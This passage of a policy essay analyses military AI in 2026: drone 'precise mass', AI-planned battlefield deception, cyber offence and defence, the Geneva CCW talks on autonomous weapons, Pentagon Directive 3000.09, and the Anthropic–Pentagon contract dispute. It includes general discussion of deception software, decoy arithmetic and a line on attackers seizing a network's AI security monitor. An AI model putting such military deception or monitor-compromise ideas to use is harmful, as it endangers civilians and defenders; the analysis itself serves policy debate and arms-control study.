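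Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who tested people's trust in AI advice, calls the wider trend "precise mass". Horowitz and Kahn define it in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* as the use of large numbers of cheap, increasingly autonomous and accurate weapons. Armies used to have to choose between accuracy and quantity. Iran's Shahed-136 drone costs $20,000 to $50,000, flies up to 2,000 kilometres and usually hits its target unless it is shot down.

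By 2 March 2026, the third day of the war, Iran had sent 689 drones and 174 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates alone. Lockheed made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025, at about $4 million each. Firing one at each drone would have used more than a year's production and cost about $2.8 billion, while the drones were worth about $24 million. Even the Coyote, a cheaper interceptor, costs $125,000. These comparisons leave out the damage the drone would have done, and a $4 million missile is well worth firing to save a radar or a barracks.

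An AGI in charge of the defence could be very good at choosing which drones to shoot down and which to let through. That might save many lives, but it couldn't shoot down any more drones once the interceptors ran out.

Expensive weapons remain useful alongside precise mass. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) recommends combining the two, because a submarine or stealth aircraft that the enemy can't locate will survive however many drones the enemy has. The value of numbers therefore depends partly on how well each side can hide its forces.

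### Fog of war machines

In the 1990s American officers predicted that they would soon be able to find and track anything that moved on the Earth's surface. Geist and Blumenthal argue in *Military Deception* (2019) that AI may instead help the side that hides. They coined the term "fog of war machine" for software that plans deception automatically.

Such software would start with complete data on its own side's forces, which the enemy lacks. One program would generate fake radar, radio or heat signals while a second tried to tell them from real ones, and each would improve by competing with the other. According to ScienceBlog, RAND imagines the machine directing swarms of decoys, timing troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage, generating false radio traffic and sometimes revealing real units to add to the confusion. Geist and Blumenthal suggest adding signs of fakery to genuine radio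 traffic, so that the enemy never gets a clean example to learn from.

Cheap decoys can defeat quite good detectors. Suppose an army has 10 real missile launchers and 90 decoys. The enemy's software flags 90 percent of real launchers as targets, but also 10 percent of decoys, so it flags nine of each. Half of the enemy's missiles would hit real launchers. With 990 decoys, the same software would flag nine launchers and 99 decoys, and the enemy would waste over 90 percent of its missiles. To hit real launchers with half its missiles again, the enemy would have to cut the software's error rate on decoys from 10 percent to below 1 percent.

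A decoy can also draw fire onto civilians. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) addresses who is legally responsible when a fog-of-war machine leads an enemy to hit the wrong target. At Minab, American officers picked a wrong target without any Iranian deception. A planner who could deliberately insert errors into a military database could cause many such strikes.

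### How hard it is to combine sensor data

RAND also gives a mathematical reason for expecting hiders to do well. Combining data from several sensors is "NP-hard", which means that every known method for solving all cases exactly takes time that grows explosively with the size of the problem. If three sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles, software has to work out which three detections belong to each vehicle, and there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match them.

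The number of combinations is less of an obstacle than it looks. There are more than two quintillion ways to match two sensors' readings of 20 vehicles, but a standard method finds the best one in a fraction of a second. With three sensors the problem becomes NP-hard, but that term describes the worst cases, which may be rare. Finding the shortest delivery route through many stops is also NP-hard, yet ordinary software gets within a few percent of the shortest route for thousands of stops. Tracking software can also rule out most matches immediately because they would require impossible movements, such as a lorry travelling 50 kilometres in a minute.

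In a battle, unlike on a delivery round, an enemy can create difficult cases on purpose. Geist and Blumenthal point out that practical methods rely on approximations that are sometimes wrong, and they think a fog of war machine could exploit the errors. To do that reliably, the hider would need a good idea of the searcher's algorithm, which the searcher would keep secret and could change every day. The hider also has a hard computing problem, because finding the best arrangement of a thousand decoys is unlikely to be easy. So NP-hardness by itself gives the hider little advantage.

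Missing information is a much more serious limit. If a launcher and a decoy give every sensor the same signal, no amount of computing can tell them apart. The searching side needs a different kind of information, perhaps from flying a drone under the camouflage net or waiting to see which one takes on fuel. An AGI could choose cleverly which ones to inspect, but each inspection would still take time and might lose a drone. Geist later made a similar case about nuclear weapons. According to *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of his book by Karadeniz (2025), he concluded that total awareness is out of reach.

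The war in Ukraine suggests that hiding has limits too. Davis doubts that the battlefield will ever be fully transparent, but he thinks cheap sensors have made it extremely hard to gather a large force unseen. Troops have to spread out, come together briefly to take an objective, and spread out again. Decoys can probably hide one real launcher among 99 fakes much more easily than they can hide a brigade crossing a river.

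This complicates RAND's advice on mass, because the square law rewards concentration. A thousand drones launched from a thousand cellars can concentrate in the air within minutes, while a tank battalion has to drive to its starting line in view of the enemy's cameras. Cheap drones therefore gain more from numbers than tanks do, both because they can concentrate this way and because they cost less.

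### Whether better code would favour defenders

Attackers have an advantage in cyberspace today because they need to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code. RAND thinks AI could weaken that advantage by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. It adds that AI systems could also become targets, since an enemy who took over a network's AI security monitor would have access to nearly everything on it.

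Whether defenders gain depends on how much AI helps each side. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and the attacker has an independent 5 percent chance of finding each. The attacker's chance of getting in is more than 99 percent. If defenders use AI to remove 95 of the flaws, that chance falls to 23 percent. But if AI also raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw to 20 percent, the chance of getting in is 67 percent.

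The evidence from 2026 gives RAND's optimism only limited support. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, also published by RAND, that cyberattacks have rarely had broad and lasting effects, largely because attackers had too few experts. He expects AI agents to ease that shortage, making strategic attacks more feasible. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents often failed to test the software they had finished, so an army that had such teams rewrite the software on its networks might replace old flaws with new ones.

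The two RAND papers could each be right about a different period. An attacker can use a better AI agent on the day it comes out, while armed forces keep ships, aircraft and much of their software for decades. Attackers would therefore gain first, and defenders would catch up as they replaced the old code. A war in the early 2030s might well come before they had done so.

### Drones, explosives and batteries

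Lacey's opening attack could use up as many drones as Ukraine makes in a year. In late 2024 Horowitz and Schwartz put Ukraine's capacity at four million drones a year, and Davis gave the same figure a year later, though Ukraine built nearly two million in 2024. A country with that capacity, about 11,000 drones a day, would need nine months to replace three million lost in a morning.

Many Ukrainian factories also depend on imported motors, cameras, chips and battery cells to build drones. A large share of these parts comes from China, which supplies Russia as well. If China cut off exports, an AGI could look for substitutes and redesign the drones around them. But drone motors need strong magnets, and few factories outside China make those in large quantities.

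Explosives may be a tighter limit than electronics. Davis reports that the United States makes 50,000 large artillery shells a month. Each holds roughly ten kilograms of explosive, so the shells use about 6,000 tonnes a year. Four million drones carrying one kilogram each would need 4,000 tonnes, a large but possible amount. Lacey thinks American industry could produce hundreds of millions of drones. Arming 200 million the same way would take 200,000 tonnes, more than 30 times as much as the shells use in a year.

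If each drone needs about 150 watt-hours, 200 million drones need as much battery capacity as about 400,000 electric cars. The world's factories make far more than that every year, but most of those factories are in China, which would be the enemy in a war over Taiwan.

Batteries also limit how much intelligence a drone can carry. Even a 300-gram lithium battery holds about 50 watt-hours, enough to run a 700-watt data-centre chip for about four minutes, which would cover an attack's final approach. Davis's estimate of roughly ten seconds, for a chip and spare battery together weighing about 1.5 kilograms, therefore seems too low. However, 1.5 kilograms is about the weight of a typical FPV warhead, so the drone might have to carry the chip and battery instead of the explosive.

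Weapons also have to reach the people who use them. The Hoover Institution calls this "deliverability", and argues that cheap weapons add to combat power only if an army can field, replace and adapt them quickly. AGI could plan deliveries very well, which would help most when drones are in the wrong warehouse but hardly at all when they haven't been made.

### How soon AGI could widen these limits

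All of these limits would loosen if AGI could design better weapons and build more factories. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that general advances in technology and economic strength have often mattered more than particular weapons. On that view, steamships and quinine did more for European empires than most guns did. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and enemies might be able to find nuclear submarines that navies had expected to stay hidden for decades.

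OpenAI sells this technology, though the paper offers the tenfold speed-up as an illustration rather than a prediction. Research could go ten times as fast only if the work that AI can't speed up takes no more than a tenth of the time now. If building sensors and testing them at sea takes 30 percent, research would be only about 3.3 times as fast even if AI made the thinking instant. A decade would then bring about 33 years of progress instead of 100, which would still be enough to upset most navies' plans.

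How quickly production can expand also varies by weapon. Lockheed hopes to raise its output of Patriot interceptors from about 600 in 2025 to 2,000 by 2027. Horowitz and Kahn think the United States could expand production of LUCAS, its copy of the Shahed, within months if it spent the money. AGI might therefore help most by designing weapons that existing factories can make. An interceptor built from car parts, for example, could be ready years before a new Patriot production line.

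Economic growth would take longer but could change more. If AGI and robots raised the growth of industrial output from 3 percent a year to 30 percent, output would double in under three years instead of about 23, and grow tenfold in about nine. No large economy has grown that fast for long, and mines, power stations and explosives plants would have to keep up. But AGI with capable robots might remove the shortage of skilled workers that past economies faced.

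| Time available | What AGI could change | What it would mostly have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or days | Tactics, targets, routes and decoy plans | Weapons in stock and sensors in place |
| Months | Drone software, simple designs, output of existing factories | The supply of explosives and the number of factories |
| Two to five years | New production lines and substitutes for imported parts | Ships, aircraft and bases ordered earlier |
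| A decade or more | The size of the economy and whole types of weapon | Geography, and rivals who have AGI too |

Armed forces would also have to put AGI to use. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on how well institutions absorb it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as its example and counts eight bottlenecks that already slow the American military's adoption of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a country can win the race to build AI and gain no military benefit from it.

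Lacey's decisive battles fall in the table's first row. A state that had used AGI for ten years before such a war could enter it with far more weapons than its enemy, including some the enemy had never seen. If its AGI had arrived only a few months before the war, it would have to fight mostly with the weapons it already had.

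## Can states and companies hold to limits?

An early lead in AGI has military value, so each side has a reason to hurry. States that accept limits on autonomous weapons have to hold back without being sure that their rivals will. In November 2026 diplomats spent a week in Geneva trying to agree on such limits. Earlier that year the Pentagon had a dispute with one of its own suppliers over them.

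### The week in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The parties add new binding rules on a weapon through a protocol to the convention.

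Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes a slower version from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, with 30 days of talks and a draft by 2028. (Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.)

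Most parties wanted negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour in September, 70 of them parties to the convention. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots put the number at 98, but Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument.

Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw "big advantages" in them and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Turkey had also stated for the record that the work should not lead to a binding instrument. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could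 accept.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last two days.

| When | What the text asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Negotiate a protocol, with "consider and formulate" as a rival wording |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
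| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept it. On 21 November, states adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will do this in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether the result is binding.

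The Swiss hosts called this a "significant step forward". The claim has some merit, because the new mandate asks for an instrument, while the previous one, according to United Nations (2025), asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument". But Russia and the United States can still block the text, its legal force or both. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions the last one had left open.

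### What the draft would have banned

The experts had already spent three years on those elements. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood that December, defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It would have banned the use of such systems if they were inherently indiscriminate, caused unnecessary suffering, or had effects that their users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The law already forbids armies to use weapons like that, so the prohibitions would have changed little.

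The more useful part was a list of measures that states "should" take:

- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during use
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it disables itself
- restrict its use to military objects.

An army that followed this list probably couldn't use Lacey's self-reprogramming systems. But the whole list was optional because it was worded with "should". The draft also had no outright ban on weapons that target people, and the ICRC (2026) asked states to add one.

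The experts adopted a weaker version on 4 September. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text no longer covered design and development, and it dropped ethical considerations and references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It still required human judgement and control.

The definition is broader than it looks. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that it depended on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as one enemy formation, and a category of targets from which the weapon chooses. The drone in Zaporizhzhia would count as autonomous under this reading, because its operators chose a kind of object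 and left the software to find one. Although Lipa chose the building himself, his Bumblebee might also count if the same drone can search for targets without a pilot, as some Ukrainian soldiers suggest.

The definition does not cover software that only proposes targets. Even the strongest version of the text would not have applied to the missiles that hit the school in Minab, because officers had approved that target.

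### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a policy the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not say how much judgement is appropriate, and it doesn't require a person to approve each strike. CDA (2025), a briefing for student debaters, says that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports. An officer could exercise judgement hours before a strike by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target. In principle, a commander's intent written in peacetime could also satisfy the directive if senior officials thought it appropriate.

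The directive's requirements are mostly procedural. Developers must test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

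In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on speeding up the military's use of AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* treats the memo as one sign that limits are weakening. The memo left the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in place, but it told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts, so that suppliers could no longer set limits stricter than the law. Any stricter limits would then depend on the Pentagon's own policies, which a defence secretary can change without asking Congress.

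### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract contained stricter limits. The company would not let the military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to drop both limits.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused the day before the deadline. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and, unlike Asaro, did not object to them in principle.

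Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude for either purpose. They objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. The objection is serious, because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives, and a commander can't depend on software that its maker might withdraw during a war. But an engine manufacturer may refuse to sell a lorry engine for use in aircraft, and few people would call that interference in aviation policy. Amodei similarly argued that the models weren't reliable enough, an argument that would no longer apply if they became so.

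On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The government normally reserves that label for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. The military used Claude in Iran the next day, which suggests that the model was hard to replace at short notice.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March, and the first rulings differed. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her. She thought it likely that the government was illegally punishing the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation that the Pentagon had made under a separate law. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the military's need to choose its suppliers during a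 war. The two orders let Anthropic work with civilian agencies but kept it out of Pentagon contracts. Both were interim and did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

Other companies accepted much looser terms. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline. Its contract bars its software from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The wording is similar to Anthropic's limit but may rule out very little, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to control each strike.

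OpenAI also said that it would run its models only in data centres, while an autonomous weapon would need a model on board. But a model in a data centre could still choose a drone's target before launch.

Elon Musk's xAI agreed to all lawful uses. In 2025 Google dropped an earlier promise not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose". Its contract is said to include wording against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but to give Google no right to veto an operation.

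Anthropic's refusal therefore kept Claude out of some uses but did not stop the Pentagon from getting similar software. A limit set by one supplier affects what an army can do only if that supplier's product is much better than the rest or if its competitors set the same limit. Competitors have a reason not to set it, because each can win the contracts the others turn down.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

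The United States and China have put one shared statement on AI and weapons in writing. When President Joe Biden met President Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, each government published an account affirming that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and does not cover software that detects an incoming attack or advises leaders on how to respond.

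The November 2026 statements on military AI are less solid. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to China's account, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", a phrase about AI in general.

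Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, "involved" is a loose word. The officers who write Lacey's commander's intent are involved in the war that follows, although none of them fights.

The nuclear promise was also easier to make, because a nuclear launch is a single decision that leaders already reserve for themselves, and neither country seems to want a machine to make it. Keeping a person in charge of thousands of drones would put an army at some disadvantage every day, so the success of the nuclear promise is weak evidence that a promise about drones would hold.

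### Why it is hard to check

Limits on autonomous drones are harder to verify than limits on missile silos, which take months to build and are visible to satellites. New software can make a drone autonomous overnight, since the computer that helps it follow a pilot's chosen target may also be able to run programs that choose targets. An inspector who examined a drone one day could not vouch for it the next. States also have good reasons to keep inspectors away from targeting software, because an enemy who understood it would know how to fool it.

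Checking how armies use their weapons is not much easier, because to someone under attack, a drone that picked its own target looks much like one that a pilot steered. Swissinfo reported before the Geneva conference that the UN and the ICRC could not confirm whether anyone had ever used a fully autonomous weapon, despite the reports from Ukraine and Russia.

Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, has called the result a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does best by cheating while the other complies.

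A state gains less from cheating on limits if its rival finds out quickly. Suppose it scores 2 points a month while both sides comply, 3 while it cheats unnoticed, and 1 once its rival has found out and abandoned the limits too. Cheating then gains one point for each month it stays secret and loses one for each month afterwards. The state comes out ahead only if the secret lasts more than half the period, which is five years in a ten-year peace but one day in a two-day war. An agreement that holds through a long peace could therefore still collapse in the first hours of the war it was meant to govern.

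Some rules would be easier to check than a ban on autonomy. Investigators can tell from wreckage whether a drone had a radio, as they did with Russia's V2U, so states could require every armed drone to carry a receiver that lets someone call it off. But a receiver doesn't prove that anyone was monitoring the drone, and it is useless under jamming. States could also keep sealed electronic records of who approved each strike and give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each record at the time. Anyone who opened a record later could then tell whether the state had altered it. This would help investigators after a suspicious strike if the state agreed to open the record and had not invented the approval when it made the record.

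Speed makes limits harder to keep, because a state that expects its enemy to switch on full autonomy at the start of a war will want the same software tested and ready. Its enemy may see those preparations as proof that the state never meant to keep the limits. Both could then enter a crisis with the prohibited software already installed, having promised not to use it.

### Surviving a rival's lead

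A state would have less reason to race, or to strike a rival that was about to win, if it could survive being behind for a while. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem with missile submarines. Neither side had to launch at the first warning, because enough of its submarines could survive a surprise attack and fire back.

Applied to AGI, the same idea would mean spreading out forces, securing networks, stockpiling weapons and keeping staffs that can work without computers. An army prepared this way might well hold out against a rival with a few months' lead until its side caught up. It would not need to trust the rival or inspect its software.

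But the approach works much less well against a ten-year lead. If AI could find submarines, a possibility raised in OpenAI's paper on international security, it would undermine the forces that made waiting safe. A country that can absorb a first strike can also start a war with less fear of retaliation, so its precautions may not reassure its neighbours.

### Bans that held and bans that failed

States have tried to ban or restrict many weapons, with very mixed results.

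| Limit | What happened | A likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships without warning, 1936 | Collapsed in the Second World War | Obeying it exposed submarines to attack |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme | The treaty had no inspections |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Most states complied; Iraq and Syria used them | Modest value against protected troops; inspections under the later treaty |
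| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Largely held | Armies gave up little, and the rule was narrow |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Most states joined, but five on or near Russia's border decided to leave in 2025 | Russia never joined |

The submarine rule is probably the closest parallel to a requirement for human control. It required a submarine to make sure a merchant ship's crew was safe before sinking the ship, which usually meant surfacing and giving up the concealment that made the submarine useful. The United States had accepted the rule, but ordered unrestricted attacks on Japanese shipping within hours of Pearl Harbor. A drone required to keep its radio link under heavy jamming would similarly give up its main advantage.

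The ban on blinding lasers gives campaigners more hope. States agreed to it through the CCW itself, before any army had come to depend on the weapons. The protocol covered only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep their rangefinders and laser-guided bombs. A ban limited to autonomous weapons that target people would be similarly narrow and would leave missile defences alone. But the armies in Ukraine are short of soldiers, and a drone that can find enemy infantry by itself would be far more useful to them than a blinding laser.

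Some campaigners now want to leave the CCW. The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) says in its title that "we must take the issue elsewhere". When the 2021 review conference also failed after Russian and American opposition, Amnesty International UK was already saying that conditions resembled those before the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Willing states negotiated both treaties outside the CCW, so no single state could veto them.

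The UN General Assembly is one possible place to negotiate limits, since it decides by vote, and 163 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons there in October 2026. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI produces only voluntary declarations, and the United States and China both declined to sign the one from February 2026. Just Security reports that the series will continue in Nairobi in April 2027.

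A treaty without the main military powers could still influence them. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War, partly because its allies had given them up. Autonomous drones would be harder to stigmatise, because a treaty's members would probably keep using piloted drones that look the same. Members that border Russia might also leave, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the landmine treaty, if they came to think that Russian drones were now attacking without a person's approval.
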